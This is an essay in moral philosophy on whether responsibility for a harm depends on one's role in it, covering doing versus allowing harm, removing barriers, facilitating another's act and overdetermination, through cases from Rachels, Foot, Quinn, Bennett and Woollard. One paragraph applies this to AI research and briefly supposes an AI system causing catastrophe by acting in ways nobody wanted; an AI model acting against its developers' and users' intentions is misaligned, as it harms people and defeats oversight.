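# Moral responsibility for harm done directly and harm done through others

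## The question and the terms it needs

Most people think that a person's responsibility for a harm depends on both how bad the harm was and what part the person played in it. Philosophers disagree about whether that is true, and about which parts count for more. The answer matters in practice. Suppose doing harm (bringing it about, as in pushing someone under water) is no worse than allowing harm (not preventing a harm one could have prevented). Then, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, nobody should object to active euthanasia where passive euthanasia is permissible, and there ought to be an outcry over the failure to prevent millions of children from dying of malnutrition, dehydration and measles.

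Take one death, and six things that a man called Carl might have done to contribute to it:

1. Carl pushes the victim off a bridge, and the victim drowns.
2. The victim slips off the bridge by himself. Carl has a rope and watches him drown.
3. The victim is falling towards a safety net, and Carl pulls the net away.
4. Carl tells an enemy where the victim is hiding, and the enemy goes there and kills him.
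5. Carl sells the enemy the gun.
6. The enemy holds the victim down in a bathtub while 110 helpers each pour in a litre of water. Carl is one of the helpers, and 100 litres would have been enough.

The bathtub comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021). The push is a plain case of doing harm, and watching with a rope in hand is a plain case of allowing it. Pulling the net away is removing a barrier: taking away something that was stopping a harm already under way. When Carl gives away the hiding place or sells the gun he is facilitating, which means making another agent's harmful act possible, easier or more likely. The enemy is then an intervening agent, a person whose own free choice comes between Carl's act and the death. If Carl knows what the enemy is planning, there is also the matter of complicity, which is responsibility for knowingly taking part in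 or assisting another's wrongdoing. The bathtub brings in overdetermination: the death has more causes than it needed, so taking away Carl's litre changes nothing. (Philosophers often use the word "enabling" for pulling the net away and also for selling the gun, which is confusing, because only the gun sale involves a second wrongdoer.)

Ordinary life makes it hard to tell whether the role itself matters, because other differences usually accompany it. People who push others off bridges usually want them dead, while people who walk past usually don't. Rescue may require sacrifice, while not pushing is usually easy. But such differences don't always accompany the role, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows with examples. A driver who runs someone over without noticing has killed without intending to, and a man may let a child drown on purpose to inherit the child's fortune. A poisoner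 has killed even if there was a 20% chance that the poison wouldn't work, while the only person able to water a plant guarantees its death by not watering it. A fair comparison therefore gives Carl the same motive, knowledge and odds in all six cases, requires the same sacrifice to act differently, and changes only how the death comes about.

### Permissibility, blame and repair

Even with all that held fixed, "does Carl's role matter?" combines three questions. The first is whether his act was permissible, meaning whether he had a justification for it, all things considered. The second is his blameworthiness, or how much blame he deserves. The third is who owes repair afterwards, or whom others may force to bear the burdens of preventing the harm.

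The answers can differ, as in Joel Feinberg's example of a backpacker caught by a blizzard, which Christie (2006) retells in *The Unwarranted Conclusions Drawn From Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co*. The backpacker breaks into an empty cabin, stays three days, eats the food and burns the furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thinks he was justified, and so not to blame, but still owes the owner compensation. Judith Jarvis Thomson supplied the distinction behind this verdict. A person infringes someone's right when he makes false something that the other had a right to have true, and violates it only if he acts wrongly or unjustly in doing so. The backpacker infringed the owner's right without violating it, but he still owes compensation.

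The Supreme Court of Minnesota (1910) reached the same combination in a real dispute, Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co. In November 1905 a storm caught the steamship Reynolds at a dock in Duluth, and no tug would come out. The crew kept the ship tied up, replacing each line as it broke or wore, and the waves threw the ship against the dock, causing $500 of damage. The court found that the crew had shown good judgment and prudent seamanship, but it still made the ship's owners pay. It compared them to a starving man who takes food without moral guilt but must pay for it once he can afford to.

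The owners had to pay because the crew had deliberately held the ship where she did the damage. If the lines had parted without any negligence and the ship had drifted into another dock, the court reasoned, the owners would have owed nothing. The crew would have been faultless either way, so their role decided who paid even though it made no difference to blame. Two judges dissented. They thought the damage was an inevitable accident, and couldn't see why renewing the ropes should create a debt when using stronger ropes from the start would not have. Christie agrees that the owners would have owed nothing if the original lines had held, and he thinks philosophers have drawn far too much from the ruling. Nothing in the case suggests that the crew's lives were in danger, and in his view nobody has to pay compensation for property destroyed to save a human life. Whether blameless people owe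 repair is therefore disputed, and pointing out that they are blameless doesn't settle it.

The question of who should bear a harm also comes up before the harm has happened. Consider a careful driver with a well-maintained car who loses control through no fault of her own and is about to kill a pedestrian. The pedestrian can save himself only by blowing up the car with her in it. Philosophers call a person liable to a harm if she has no right against it in the circumstances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there are three main views of what makes a person liable, none of which implies that the driver deserves blame. The first is that liability requires blameworthiness, so the driver isn't liable. Jeff McMahan ties liability to moral responsibility and thinks she is liable, because she knew that driving is risky and chose to drive. Thomson thinks she is liable simply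 because she will otherwise violate the pedestrian's right not to be killed, whatever her state of mind.

Whether an act is permissible is also a separate question from how much blame it deserves. Warren Quinn, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, thought that doing harm takes much more to justify than allowing it, but denied that an unjustified killing must therefore be worse than an unjustified letting die. He compared this to privacy. The police need less justification to enter a home than an ordinary citizen does, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. Quinn thought blame depends mostly on motive and expected harm, and much less on how strong a reason it would have taken to override the right. If he is right, Carl's role could greatly affect what he may do without changing how much blame he deserves for acting wrongly.

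T. M. Scanlon holds that a person can be blamed even for a permissible act, because blame depends on what his reasons reveal about his attitudes to others. In *Moral Dimensions*, Scanlon (2008) argues that part of the appeal of tying permissibility to a person's reasons is illusory. For example, a difference in aims may seem to explain why tactical bombing seems different from a terror campaign that kills the same number of noncombatants. Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, explains that, on Scanlon's view, people confuse whether an act is permissible with a criticism of how the agent decided. A Mafioso who pays for his dinner only because he feels like showing off has acted permissibly but shown his host no respect. Lillehammer doubts that permissibility can always be separated from reasons. If someone tells an embarrassing truth about a friend purely to humiliate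 him, the aim seems to be what makes the act wrong. That objection seems fair, but it concerns acts whose nature depends on their purpose, and selling a gun isn't obviously one of them.

### Causing a death and being to blame for it

Carl is causally responsible for a death if he caused it, but that alone does not make him morally responsible for it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* notes, a young child can cause many things without being morally responsible for any of them. An adult who flips a switch may also cause an explosion that he had no reason to expect, and causing it does not settle whether he deserves blame.

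According to a principle of Carolina Sartorio's, a person who is responsible for X is also responsible for Y if X causes Y and he meets the relevant conditions on knowledge. The principle clearly applies to the push. It applies to the gun sale only if the sale counts as a cause of the death even though the enemy freely chose to shoot. Watching from the bridge raises a different problem, because some philosophers think an omission is a mere absence and can't cause anything. They can still hold Carl responsible, since it may be enough for responsibility that the man would have lived if Carl had thrown the rope.

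Then there are the conditions of blame proper. Philosophers usually name two, control and knowledge.

Philosophers disagree about whether control requires that the person could have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt's best-known example, from 1969, casts doubt on this requirement. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and is ready to interfere with Jones's deliberation if he wavers. Jones performs it without wavering, so Black does nothing. Jones couldn't have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible, because he acted for his own reasons. Critics reply that the example either assumes determinism, which begs the question against anyone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility, or leaves Jones some alternative. Many philosophers now understand control as the ability to guide one's conduct by reasons, whether or not one could have done otherwise.

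For knowledge, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) has the case of John, who presses a wall button and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks her arm. To be blameworthy, John plausibly has to be aware of four things:

- what he is doing (starting the treadmill with Mary on it)
- that it is wrong, or at least that it has the features that make it wrong
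- what may follow from it
- that he could do something else instead

Philosophers dispute every item. Some say John must have foreseen a broken arm, others that it's enough if he foresaw that somebody would get hurt. That dispute matters a good deal for a gun seller, who may have a fair idea that someone will get shot but no idea who. Responsibility probably doesn't require knowledge in the strict sense, though. Gideon Rosen imagines a man who poisons his wife with arsenic bought from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. The man wasn't justified in believing the chemist, so he didn't know it was arsenic, but that makes him no less to blame.

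If John mistook the button for a light switch, he has an excuse. An excuse blocks blame for a wrong act, whereas a justification means that the act wasn't wrong. Ignorance usually doesn't excuse someone, or doesn't fully excuse them, when it is their own fault, for instance if John ignored a clear warning sign above the button.

In *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, Blomberg (2023) offers a fuller list of conditions that he hopes most readers will accept as sufficient: direct control over the act, awareness of what one is doing, awareness of its moral significance, the capacity for moral feelings such as guilt, and motives that are one's own and not the product of manipulation. He adds that who did a thing and who is responsible for it are separate questions. Perhaps nobody would say that Carl the informer killed the victim, but he may still be responsible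 for the killing.

### Two starting points

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines consequentialism as the view that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. If Carl's choice decided whether the victim lived, and the results are otherwise the same, a consequentialist sees no difference in rightness between the push, the rope and the net. The bathtub case raises a different problem because Carl's litre made no difference to whether the victim lived.

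An act can be judged by its actual consequences or by its expected ones. *Consequentialism* (2020) gives the example of someone who saves the baby Hitler with no idea of what he will become. Judged by its actual results, the rescue was wrong, though blameless. Because it sounds absurd to call saving a baby wrong, some consequentialists distinguish the act with the best actual results from the act with the best expected results, and judge people by the second.

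For a consequentialist, a person's role in a harm matters at most as evidence of his motives or of the danger he poses. A man who pushes people off bridges may be more dangerous to others than one who doesn't throw ropes, and the way he acted may reveal his motives. Consequentialists use blame to influence what people do next. Moritz Schlick, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, held that asking who is responsible is just asking whom it would be effective to punish or reward. J. J. C. Smart thought that calling someone responsible for an act meant that he would have refrained from it if he had been given a motive to. Critics complain that this approach leaves out the attitude in blame, which looks back at what a particular person did. It could also, in exceptional cases, favour blaming someone known to be innocent.

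A constraint is a moral rule against doing something even when doing it would have the better outcome. Carl, for example, might have to refrain from pushing one man even if the push would stop two other people from being pushed. Most defenders of constraints allow exceptions when the stakes are high enough. They don't all accept the same constraints, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they typically accept at least some of these claims: causing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, preventing someone from being saved, or facilitating another person's harmful act; and harm that someone intends, or that uses the victim as a means, is harder to justify than harm as a side effect.

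In a 2004 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs, Samuel Scheffler argues that a person has a special responsibility for what he himself does. Anyone who holds himself to a moral rule takes himself to be in charge of regulating his own conduct. Regulating conduct is something he does, not something he merely lets happen, so he already attaches special importance to what he does. Scheffler then argues that the rules themselves must reflect this importance. Rules that required everyone simply to produce the best available outcome would treat people's agency as an instrument, but he holds that whether a wrongdoer deserves blame doesn't depend on whether blaming him would do any good. Schlick and Smart would reject that last claim, so much of the disagreement is about what blame is for.

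The question arises for AI researchers because few of them would ever cause harm directly, as Carl does when he pushes. If advanced AI caused a catastrophe, the harm would probably pass through a company that trained and released the system, a user who misused it, or the system itself acting in ways nobody wanted. Someone doing capabilities research, which makes AI systems able to do more, would have supplied a means, or added a small part to something that thousands of people built. Someone doing safety research, which aims to make the systems less likely to cause harm, might still have helped a company sell them. It is also unclear whether an AI system could count as an intervening agent, like the enemy with the gun, or would be more like the gun.

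## Doing harm and allowing harm

In the two simplest of Carl's roles, he either pushes the victim off the bridge or stands by with a rope in hand while the victim drowns. James Rachels denied that this difference matters in itself. In *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975), he proposed to test this with two cases that are identical except that a man kills a child in the first and lets a child die in the second. If the cases differed in any other way, nobody could be confident about which difference had produced the verdict.

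### The bathtub

Futility Closet's *Action and Guilt* (2011) reproduces a passage in which Smith, who stands to gain if his young cousin dies, drowns the boy in the bath. Jones stands to gain in the same way and sneaks into the bathroom to drown his own six-year-old cousin, but just then the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones is delighted. He stands by, ready to push the boy's head back under if he has to, but the boy drowns without his help.

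Rachels asks whether either man behaved better, and expects the answer to be no. He infers that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. If the killings people hear about are usually worse, the reason must be something else, such as the killer's motive or how little he would have had to give up to avoid killing.

Most people do struggle to see a difference between Smith and Jones. Richard Trammell suspected that this says little about killing, because both men are so malicious that nobody would notice a smaller difference between them. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* credits him with this objection, which dates from the same year as Rachels's article.)

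Scott Hill argues that the two cases aren't alike. Jones could either kill his cousin or let him die, but Smith couldn't merely let his cousin die, because the boy was in no danger until Smith arrived. Hill adds a third man, who finds his cousin already drowning and chooses to kill him anyway. Hill thinks this man behaves worse than both Smith and Jones, and that the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die. But a man who kills someone already about to die seems to want to do the killing himself, and people may be reacting to that instead.

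Frances Kamm tests the pair differently, by supposing that the child could be brought back to life, but only by killing the man responsible. She claims that it would be permissible to kill Smith for this purpose but not Jones. Some readers may doubt that Jones should be spared, since he was ready to drown the child himself. If Kamm is right, though, Carl's role could affect what others may do to him to undo the harm, even if he deserves the same blame either way.

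Shelly Kagan also rejects the distinction, but he objects to Rachels's inference. Even if Smith and Jones are equally bad, this shows that killing is never worse in itself than letting die only if a factor that matters in one case must make a difference in every case. That assumes moral factors add, each contributing a fixed amount to the total. Kagan asks why they should add rather than, say, multiply. A factor that multiplies another makes no difference when the other is zero.

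He also points out that the same method can produce the opposite result. *If This Is My Body* (Woollard 2013) gives a pair of cases that does this. A poisonous snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he reaches a hospital at once. In one version, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped. Bob could stop it with his car, but he would then reach the hospital too late, so he drives on and Victor dies. In the other version, the boulder is blocking Bob's only road, so he pushes it out of the way, and it rolls down the slope and kills Victor. Most people think Bob may drive on but may not push the boulder. If one pair of cases could settle the general question, the bathtub pair would prove that killing is no worse than letting die and the boulder pair would prove that it is worse, so one pair can't be enough. Some philosophers still defend Rachels's method, but the simple inference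 from the bathtub cases to killing in general seems to fail.

### What the bathtub can't reveal

Philippa Foot agrees with Rachels about the bathtub case but rejects his conclusion. In *Killing and Letting Die*, she distinguishes a negative duty not to interfere with someone from a positive duty to provide goods or services. Smith breaks a negative duty, while Jones breaks a positive one, because charity and the special care that adults owe children both require him to pull the boy out. The two wrongs may be equally bad, but they differ in kind, and circumstances can cancel one duty while leaving the other in force.

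In Foot's example, rescuers in a jeep are hurrying to save five people from the tide. On the way they hear of one other person in danger elsewhere, and they leave him to die because they can't save him as well as the five. In a second version, the one person is trapped on a narrow, rocky road, and the jeep can only get through by driving over him. In both versions the choice is between one death and five. Foot thinks the rescuers may leave him to die in the first version but must not drive over him in the second.

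Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, turns this into a claim about how much it takes to justify an act. The bathtub cases can't test that claim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that saving two lives is enough to justify letting one person die, while killing one person would require saving a hundred. Smith and Jones stand to gain only money, which falls far short of both thresholds, so both act wrongly and their cases can't show that the thresholds differ. The jeep cases can, because saving five lives is enough to justify letting one person die but not killing one.

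Suppose Carl is on his way to save five people when he comes to the bridge. If Quinn is right, Carl may let the man drown but may not push him in to get past, even though his motive and the number of deaths would be the same. But Quinn ties blame mainly to motive and expected harm. So if Carl pushes the man in to save the five, he acts wrongly but from a decent motive, and may deserve much less blame than if he had watched him drown for an inheritance. If he wants only the inheritance, he deserves about as much blame for watching the man drown as for pushing him in.

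Role would still affect blame indirectly, because it can determine whether Carl did anything wrong. But it would be a mistake to infer equal permissibility from equal blame, as Rachels does, and just as mistaken to assume that someone who merely let a death happen must deserve less blame.

### Four ways to draw the line

None of this explains what distinguishes doing harm from allowing it. Pushing and watching are easy to classify, but many ways of contributing to harm are not, so philosophers have looked for a test.

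**Foot's sequences.** Foot notes that people think of a death as the result of a particular sequence of events, as a coroner does when stating its cause, and she asks how a given person was related to that sequence. On her account, he does harm if he started the sequence or kept it going when it would have stopped. He allows harm if he failed to stop it or removed a barrier that was holding it back. The distinction doesn't depend on whether he moved, since an actor generally spoils a performance by failing to turn up.

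Foot admits that it isn't always possible to pick out one sequence. She mentions a lawyers' puzzle about a man crossing the desert. One enemy has made a hole in his water barrel, and another has put brine in it. She accepts some vagueness in rare cases like this.

Quinn's counterexample is harder to dismiss. A helpful man usually lights his aged neighbour's furnace before it runs out of fuel. One day he rushes off to save some friends instead, and the neighbour dies. The man has surely allowed the death rather than caused it as a killer would. But it's odd to say that the neighbour was already in danger before the man left, so the man doesn't seem to have let an existing harmful sequence continue.

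*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, a critical survey of these tests, replies that timing doesn't matter. A driver who leaves someone in the path of a boulder allows the death whether he passes while the boulder is rolling or several hours earlier. The sequence leading to the death only has to be suitably independent of what the agent does. This answers the furnace case but leaves "suitably independent" unexplained. It can't mean causally independent, because if the man could have done nothing about the death, it would be strange to say that he either did or allowed it.

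According to Quinn, an agent does harm if the contribution of his that most directly explains the harm is an action, and allows harm if it is a failure to act. One contribution is less direct than another if it explains the harm only by explaining the other. Suppose Carl drives past a man in the path of a boulder because he has two injured people in the car. Driving is an action, but it contributes to the man's death only because it explains why Carl didn't stop to help. His failure to stop is more direct, so he allows the death. If Carl had pushed the boulder at the man, the push would be his most direct contribution, so he would be doing harm.

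Some people allow harm by acting, which is a problem for Quinn's test. In Jonathan Bennett's example, a benefactor phones his attorney to cancel a payment that would have fed a starving child. His most direct contribution to the harm is an action, the phone call, but he seems merely to have withheld his own money. Quinn conceded that his test might need special amendments for such cases but never supplied them. Bennett also complained that Quinn doesn't say what an action is, so it is unclear why "failing to help" isn't an action, or why pushing a boulder isn't just a failure to leave it where it is.

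Quinn makes one amendment, for people who do harm without acting. You are on a train heading towards some drowning people you want to rescue, and someone is tied to the tracks ahead. You could stop the train, but you let it run because you want to reach the drowning people. Quinn thinks you have killed the person on the tracks, because the train was acting as your agent. He thinks you would not have killed anyone if you had let it run for some other reason and wouldn't have minded someone else stopping it. This seems awkward, because whether you do harm now depends partly on why you left the train alone, and a fair test of Carl's role was supposed to hold his motives fixed and vary only the role.

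**Bennett's "most ways of behaving" test.** In *Morality and Consequences*, Bennett (1980) wanted a distinction with no moral content, so that he could draw it before any moral argument began. Ordinary words don't meet that standard, because whether people say that someone killed a houseplant by not watering it depends largely on whether watering it was his job. Bennett therefore asked whether a thing happened because the person did something or because he didn't.

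Bennett distinguishes doing harm from allowing it by finding the least informative fact about a person's behaviour that completes the explanation of the harm, then asking whether that fact is positive or negative. Suppose Carl goes jogging while a man drowns. His jogging would explain the death, but so would the much less informative fact that he didn't throw the man a rope. Bennett doesn't use grammar to decide whether a fact is positive, because anyone can invent a positive-sounding verb for not throwing a rope. Instead, he measures how much the fact rules out. Imagine a square in which every point is one exact way Carl could have moved his body. "Carl pushed him" covers a tiny part of the square, while "Carl didn't throw the rope" covers almost all of it. Roughly, Carl does harm if most of the ways he could have behaved would not have led to the death, and allows it if most of them would.

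The usual counterexamples are a pair of cases that Quinn used against this test, both about a man called Henry.

- In Immobility 1, if Henry stays completely still, dust will settle on a tiny electric circuit and close it, setting off an explosion that kills Bill. Any movement at all will keep the dust from settling.
- In Immobility 2, any movement will trigger a motion detector, which sets off an explosion and kills Bill. Bill lives only if Henry stays completely still.

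In Immobility 1, almost anything Henry could do would save Bill, so on Bennett's test Henry does harm by sitting still and letting the dust settle. In Immobility 2, almost anything he could do would kill Bill, so he merely allows harm if he waves an arm and sets off the bomb. Most people would classify both cases the other way round. They would also judge that, if it were necessary to save five other people, Henry could stay still in Immobility 1 but couldn't move in Immobility 2.

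Bennett replied that people are relying on a rule of thumb. Keeping still is hardly ever the only way to bring something about, so they assume that a motionless person must be allowing whatever happens. That assumption can be wrong. Suppose someone finds himself sitting on another person's chest, and she will suffocate unless he shifts his weight. If he stays put, he seems to kill her. This case refutes the slogan that you can't do anything by doing nothing, but it doesn't make waving an arm at a motion detector look any more like a case of allowing.

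Even if Bennett's test worked perfectly, it would not help defenders of the distinction. If Carl could have saved a man and didn't, it hardly seems to matter how many other ways of moving would also have left the man to die. Bennett accepts this. He thinks killing usually seems worse because it is usually easier to avoid, and that there is no moral difference when avoiding the harm would be equally hard. He also rejects the defence that someone who lets a man die has only left things as they would have been without him. Someone who wasn't there would have had nothing to do with the death, but Carl could have prevented it and chose not to.

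**Woollard's complete sequence.** Fiona Woollard tries to specify which facts belong in Foot's sequences. She calls a fact substantial if it is suited to be a link in a causal chain, such as the fact that a boulder is rolling downhill. Other facts, such as the fact that there was no wall in the way, are normally only background conditions. In the cases she discusses, positive facts are substantial and negative ones usually aren't. On her account, an agent does harm if an unbroken sequence of substantial facts runs from his behaviour to the harm, and allows it if his behaviour makes a difference only through a background condition.

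When Bob pushes the boulder, every link in the chain is substantial. When he doesn't drive into its path, the only relevant fact about him is that he didn't do something, which is background. Woollard says the same if Bob drives away his own parked car, which would have stopped the boulder, because his driving matters only in that it leaves no car there. But if the car belongs to Victor, the victim, Woollard thinks Bob does harm by moving it, because taking away the victim's own protection counts as a link in the chain.

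Guns pose a problem for this account. In most guns a small catch, the sear, holds back a spring, and pulling the trigger moves the catch out of the way. So if Bob buys a gun that is already cocked and shoots Victor with it, he has only removed a barrier that belongs to him. The account then implies that he merely allowed Victor to die, which is absurd. Woollard answers that the sear, besides being a barrier, creates the pressure that fires the bullet. She amends the account so that a missing barrier counts as a link if the barrier was part of what caused the harm.

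That repair is reasonable, but Woollard's appeal to ownership is more controversial. Bennett kept morality out of the distinction and found that it had no moral weight. On Woollard's account, whether someone did harm depends on what belongs to whom, so it is less surprising that her distinction turns out to matter morally. She thinks this dependence is proper because doing harm is fundamentally a way of intruding on someone else, and we can't say what counts as an intrusion without knowing what belongs to whom.

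### Why should the line matter?

Quinn's defence rests on a person's say over his own body. Suppose morality allowed people to injure or kill someone whenever others stood to gain more than he stood to lose. The man trapped on the road in front of the jeep could refuse to be run over, but his refusal would make no difference. If the others stood to gain more, running him over would be allowed despite his refusal, and if not, it would be ruled out whatever he said. Quinn concludes that the man's body would in effect "belong to the human community". For it to be his own, his say over it must sometimes outweigh the greater needs of others.

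This explains why there should be some constraint. Frances Howard-Snyder objects that it doesn't explain why the constraint should concern doing harm. One could equally divide rights into those of children and those of adults, or into rights over the upper half of the body and rights over the lower half, and give one set priority whenever they clashed. Those divisions are silly, but she thinks "their rationale seems no worse than Quinn's". Quinn argued that it would be incoherent to give rights to aid priority over rights against interference. Even if he was right, that doesn't show that rights should be divided into these two kinds.

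Woollard tries to fill this gap. In her sense, something belongs to a person if he has special authority over its use. That requires protection from two kinds of imposition, which Kamm's car cases illustrate. If a driver hits a pedestrian, the driver's behaviour imposes on the pedestrian's body. If morality required the driver to swerve into a tree to save the pedestrian from some other danger, the pedestrian's needs would impose on the driver. Protecting people from the first kind of imposition requires a constraint against doing harm, and protecting them from the second requires a permission to allow harm, at least when preventing it would take a substantial sacrifice. Neither protection is absolute, and Woollard accepts that a car still belongs to someone even if he must use it to take a heart attack victim to hospital.

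Woollard argues that a stronger claim over our bodies, one that forbade others both to damage them and to let them come to harm, would undermine itself, because if everyone had to use their bodies to protect everyone else's, nobody would be free to use their own. A person's authority over her body isn't infringed if she gets soaked in the rain next to somebody with a spare umbrella. By contrast, dividing rights by the upper and lower half of the body would leave half of each person open to use by others, so Woollard's argument does answer Howard-Snyder.

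Woollard also replies to Bennett, who thought it obviously didn't matter how many ways of moving would have led to a death. A duty to throw a rope specifies fairly exactly what Carl must do with his body at that moment, while a duty not to push leaves him free to do nearly anything else. Bennett was therefore measuring how much of a person's freedom a duty takes away. This works well for ordinary cases but badly for Immobility 2, in which the duty not to kill Bill requires Henry to sit completely still. Woollard uses Bennett's account of positive facts only to show that some account is available, and she would need a better one to deal with Henry's case.

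*Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, an online essay, raises a more basic doubt by arguing that the difference between doing and allowing harm doesn't matter to victims in the right way. Victor ends up under the boulder whether Bob pushed it or drove on. Woollard could reply that Victor has an interest in his authority over his body as well as in staying alive. But he would presumably accept a greater risk of people pushing boulders at him in return for a much smaller risk of dying under one. Woollard also acknowledges that her argument is conditional, and a consequentialist can deny that people's bodies belong to them in her sense. She thinks that denial is highly implausible, and most people would probably agree, but it isn't incoherent.

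Even defenders of the distinction have to allow for exceptions. The most famous is the runaway trolley, which a bystander can turn away from five people and onto a track where it will kill one. Turning it seems to be doing harm and leaving it alone seems to be allowing harm, yet many people think the bystander may turn it. Foot argued that the bystander diverts a fatal sequence instead of starting a new one. Similarly, one may divert a flood towards an area with fewer people but may not start a flood to put out a fire. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who introduced the bystander, later decided that he may not turn the trolley. Few people would turn it on themselves, and she thought it wrong to impose on a stranger a sacrifice that one wouldn't make oneself.

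According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Derek Parfit thought trolley cases show that it doesn't matter which group a threat is already heading towards. Kamm replies with a case in which there are five people on each track. If doing and allowing harm were morally equivalent, it would make no difference whether the bystander turned the trolley, but clearly he must not turn it. So turning a trolley away from five people and towards one may be permissible even though the distinction between doing and allowing harm matters.

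### The poisoned teapot

So far each person has had one chance to affect what happens. In real life people often start something and then have time to stop it.

Suppose a woman has put a lethal dose of poison in a teapot from which one man drinks every afternoon, and she can still warn him. If she says nothing, she will let her earlier act become a killing, but she won't exactly be killing him by her silence. Jason Hanna and Ingmar Persson have both asked what a defender of the distinction between doing and allowing harm should say about her.

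Suppose first that she can either warn the man or save five strangers from drowning, but doesn't have time to do both. It seems she must warn the man. If keeping silent were merely allowing harm, she would be choosing between allowing one death and allowing five, and she should save the five. So her silence must be worse than merely allowing harm.

Now suppose that five people are about to drink from the pot. She can warn them only by driving down a narrow mountain path and running over an innocent person who is lying there unconscious. It seems wrong for her to do this. If keeping silent were as bad as doing harm, she would be choosing between killing one person and killing five, and she ought to kill the one. So her silence can't be as bad as doing harm.

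Each verdict seems right, and together they mean that letting oneself do harm is somewhere between doing and allowing. This is awkward for defenders, who have to explain both why her past act matters and why it doesn't matter more. Hanna argues that any explanation of one tends to prove too much. If her own agency is so important that she must put her victim before five strangers, it is unclear why she may not kill one person to avoid becoming the killer of five. But if only what she does now counts, it shouldn't matter who poisoned the tea.

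Persson objects to both halves. He finds it mysterious that what someone is doing at present should have special importance, and he thinks that caring more about one's own wrongs than about everyone else's smacks of "repulsive moral self-indulgence". He gives the example of a woman who feels a spasm coming on in her finger, which is resting on the trigger of a gun. If she doesn't suppress it, the gun will go off and kill someone. Persson can't see why a twitch inside her body should matter more than an equally dangerous event outside it.

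Unruh (2021), in *Letting Climate Change*, replies that the poisoner's silence is an unusual case of allowing harm. The poisoner wronged the man by putting him at risk, and people have special obligations to those they have wronged, so she must warn him before helping strangers. But she may not run over the man on the path, because an obligation to make up for a wrong doesn't entitle anyone to kill a third person to fulfil it, just as a debt doesn't entitle anyone to steal. Unruh uses the special obligation to explain both verdicts, without adding a third category between doing and allowing harm.

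Hanna had rejected this explanation because it doesn't cover people who haven't wronged anyone yet. Suppose someone has a condition that will make her violent in her sleep. The drug that would cure it is expensive, and the money would prevent much more harm if she gave it away. It seems she should buy the drug, although she has no past victim to make amends to. Unruh answers that obligations can also come from wrongs a person can foresee committing. A man prone to drunk driving ought to book a cab before he goes out, even if donating the fare to an effective charity would have saved a life.

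A bigger difficulty arises if the poisoner did nothing wrong. Suppose somebody had labelled a jar of arsenic as sugar, and she put it in the tea in good faith. Once she finds out, it still seems that she should rush back to her own victims before helping strangers. Unruh suggests that she should take responsibility for what she did even though she wasn't to blame, as a careful lorry driver might after running over a child. That may well be right, but then the special obligation comes from the fact that the act was hers, whether or not it was a culpable wrong, and Persson asked why that fact should matter so much. People also disagree about whether someone who causes damage blamelessly owes anything for it, as the dispute over the steamship in Duluth showed.

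Unruh admits that the strength of these intuitions is hard to justify. Suppose the poisoner is only 75% sure that she put arsenic rather than sugar in the tea, and she can either go back and pour it away or save five strangers who have certainly swallowed arsenic. It still seems to Unruh that she may pour away the tea, though this looks a little like wanting to keep one's hands clean.

In one of Hanna's cases, a woman started something last week that would have killed five people. Five minutes ago she pressed a button that will save them but will also kill one other person. She can now press a second button, which would save the one and leave the five to die. Hanna expects defenders of the distinction to say that she must press the second button, since she should never have pressed the first. Unruh thinks one could equally argue that the five are now safe and that she may not put them back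 in danger. The distinction between doing and allowing harm supports neither answer, because she would be letting herself do harm whichever she chose.

Unruh points out that cases like the poisoned teapot are common where years pass between an act and the harm. A government that pays for coal-fired power stations does harm by contributing to climate change. If it could prevent some of that harm fifty years later and doesn't, it lets itself do harm, even though different people are in office by then. Unruh's smaller example is a city council that bought cheap, faulty switchboards for its railway and never replaced them. Like the poisoner, the council lets itself do harm. An interest group that had no part in buying the switchboards, but could have pressed the council to replace them, merely allows the harm.

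## Removing a barrier that was holding harm back

Carl pulls the safety net away from under a falling man, who dies. This resembles pushing the man, because Carl acts. It also resembles standing by with a rope and not using it, because Carl didn't start the fall.

People's verdicts on such cases vary a good deal, as four examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show:

- Someone jumps from a burning building. A firefighter sets up a net that stands by itself and runs off to help elsewhere. The jumper's enemy takes the net away, and the jumper dies.
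- A doctor has just plugged a patient into a respirator. Five more patients arrive who will die without it, so the doctor unplugs the first patient, who dies.
- A donor learns that his accountant has misunderstood him and is about to sign away 10% of his income to save people in a remote village. He phones to stop the transfer.
- An innocent man is standing on a gallows with a noose around his neck. Somebody pulls the lever, the trapdoor opens and the man hangs.

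The enemy and the person at the lever seem to do harm, while the doctor and the donor seem only to allow it, even though all four act by removing something that was preventing a death.

### All doings, or all allowings

Quinn and Bennett treat all four cases as doing harm, because each death results from something the person did. That seems right for the enemy and the gallows but odd for the donor, just as it seemed odd for Bennett's benefactor.

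One response is to accept the odd result but deny that it condemns anybody. *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005) takes roughly this line. On its account, a person lets something happen only if it would also have happened had he made no decision, for instance because he was unconscious. An unconscious doctor would have left the respirator running, so the doctor who unplugs it causes the death, even though the illness is what kills the patient. The paper calls it absurd to think that people may not withdraw aid that they were free never to give. It argues that if withdrawing aid can be causing death and still be as permissible as never giving it, then the distinction between killing and letting die has no moral weight. That last step seems too quick, because a defender of the distinction can admit that some ways of causing death are easy to justify and still think that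 most are not.

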